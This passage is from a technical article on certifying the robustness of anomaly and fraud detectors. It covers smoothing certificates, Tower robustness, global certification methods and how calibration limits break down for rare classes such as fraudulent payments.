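where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal cumulative distribution function. The noise clouds around the old and new positions of an input overlap, which limits the loss on that input to $\psi$ of the distance it moved. Since $\psi$ flattens out as distance grows, moving some inputs far and others not at all cannot push the average loss above $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

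With $\sigma=0.5$ and an average movement of 0.1, accuracy drops by at most 8.0 percentage points. Both the guarantee and the limit on movement are averages over all inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that an adversary can move some inputs less and more vulnerable ones further. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, an average movement of 0.1 over all payments allows each fraud to move by 100 when the other payments stay unchanged. The adversary could hide every fraud while reducing accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

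The remedy is to apply the theorem to the anomalies alone. If the frauds move by at most 0.1 on average, recall drops by at most 8.0 percentage points. A test in which the noisy detector catches all 299 frauds then supports a recall of at least 91.0% after the shift. The researchers used 100,000 samples for each certificate in their image experiments, and most banks could not supply that many frauds.

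The theorem also assumes that labels stay the same, by assigning an infinite distance to any change of label. A change in the base rate therefore exceeds every budget unless the operator treats anomalies and normal inputs separately. A new type of fraud may also lie too far from the old ones for a small budget to cover.

The approach works best for known changes, such as different lighting in front of a factory camera. The distance can then measure the change in lighting instead of pixel values. For one kind of colour shift on CIFAR-10, specially chosen noise gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for shifts of any size.

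### Global estimates that average over random changes

Mu and Lim propose a measure called Tower robustness, which is the probability of a correct decision when one draws a random input and then a random point from its perturbation set. This measure averages over the points in the set, whereas a certificate covers the worst one.

In the four-point detector, the anomaly at 3.3 can move anywhere between 2.8 and 3.8, and 80% of that range lies above the threshold of 3. The normal input at 2.7 is also safe over 80% of its range, and the other two inputs are safe everywhere, so tower robustness is 90% but certified accuracy is only 50%. The gap can become extreme when each input has more numbers, because random changes may almost never hit a weakness that an adversary can exploit every time.

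Mu and Lim prove that Tower robustness is at least as high as the probability of a deterministic certificate for a correct decision. The reverse does not hold, so high Tower robustness does not guarantee any certified recall. Tower robustness suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, if future inputs resemble the test inputs and the disturbances match the assumed distribution.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) replaces the test set with a program that generates inputs. The method perturbs each generated input at random and records how clearly the network decides. For some of the inputs, it also estimates the risk of failure with a method that takes more computation. It then fits a linear model that predicts this risk from the first measurements, and averages the predictions over all generated inputs. The accuracy of the result is limited by the generator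 and the linear model. A generator could relieve the shortage of anomalies, but only for the types its author thought of.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification* bounds how far a ReLU network's output can change anywhere in the input domain, rather than taking an average. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, a type of optimization with both whole-number and continuous variables. If the score can never fall by more than $c$, no future anomaly that scores above $\gamma+c$ can evade detection. However, the operator still needs a sample of anomalies to estimate how many will score that high.

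### Proxy certificates and the rare class

The fast certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* limit how often the method approves a decision that an attack has changed. The limit holds on average over future inputs, possible calibration sets and the random noise. It assumes that the future inputs, before any attack, are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their order carries no information. The default limit is 5%, or 5.1% after adding the 0.1% error level of the smoothing certificates used in calibration.

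To allow for attacks, the method calibrates on clean inputs with a stricter limit, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma)$, which is 1.60% at $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the average rate of false approvals stayed at or below this limit, but the rate varied between calibration sets. It averaged 0.99% with 100 calibration images (standard deviation 0.97 points) and 1.59% with 5,000 (standard deviation 0.26 points).

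The rate also varied by class, even though all ten classes were equally common. It was 2.63% for trucks and 0.74% for dogs, and four classes exceeded 1.60%. The rate can be much higher for a rare class. Under an average limit of 5%, a class that makes up 10% of inputs can have a false-approval rate of 50%, and any class that makes up 5% or less can have a rate of 100%. Frauds that the detector misses without an attack don't count towards the limit, because no attack has changed the decision.

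If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the overall rate of false approvals would have to be limited to 0.005% to ensure that they affect at most 5% of frauds. At the same radius and noise level, the method would then need about 177,000 calibration inputs before it could approve anything, compared with at least 62 if it were calibrated on frauds alone. The paper suggests a separate approval threshold for each class, which requires more calibration data. But the true class of a new input is unknown, so an anomaly detector would have to apply the stricter threshold to every payment.
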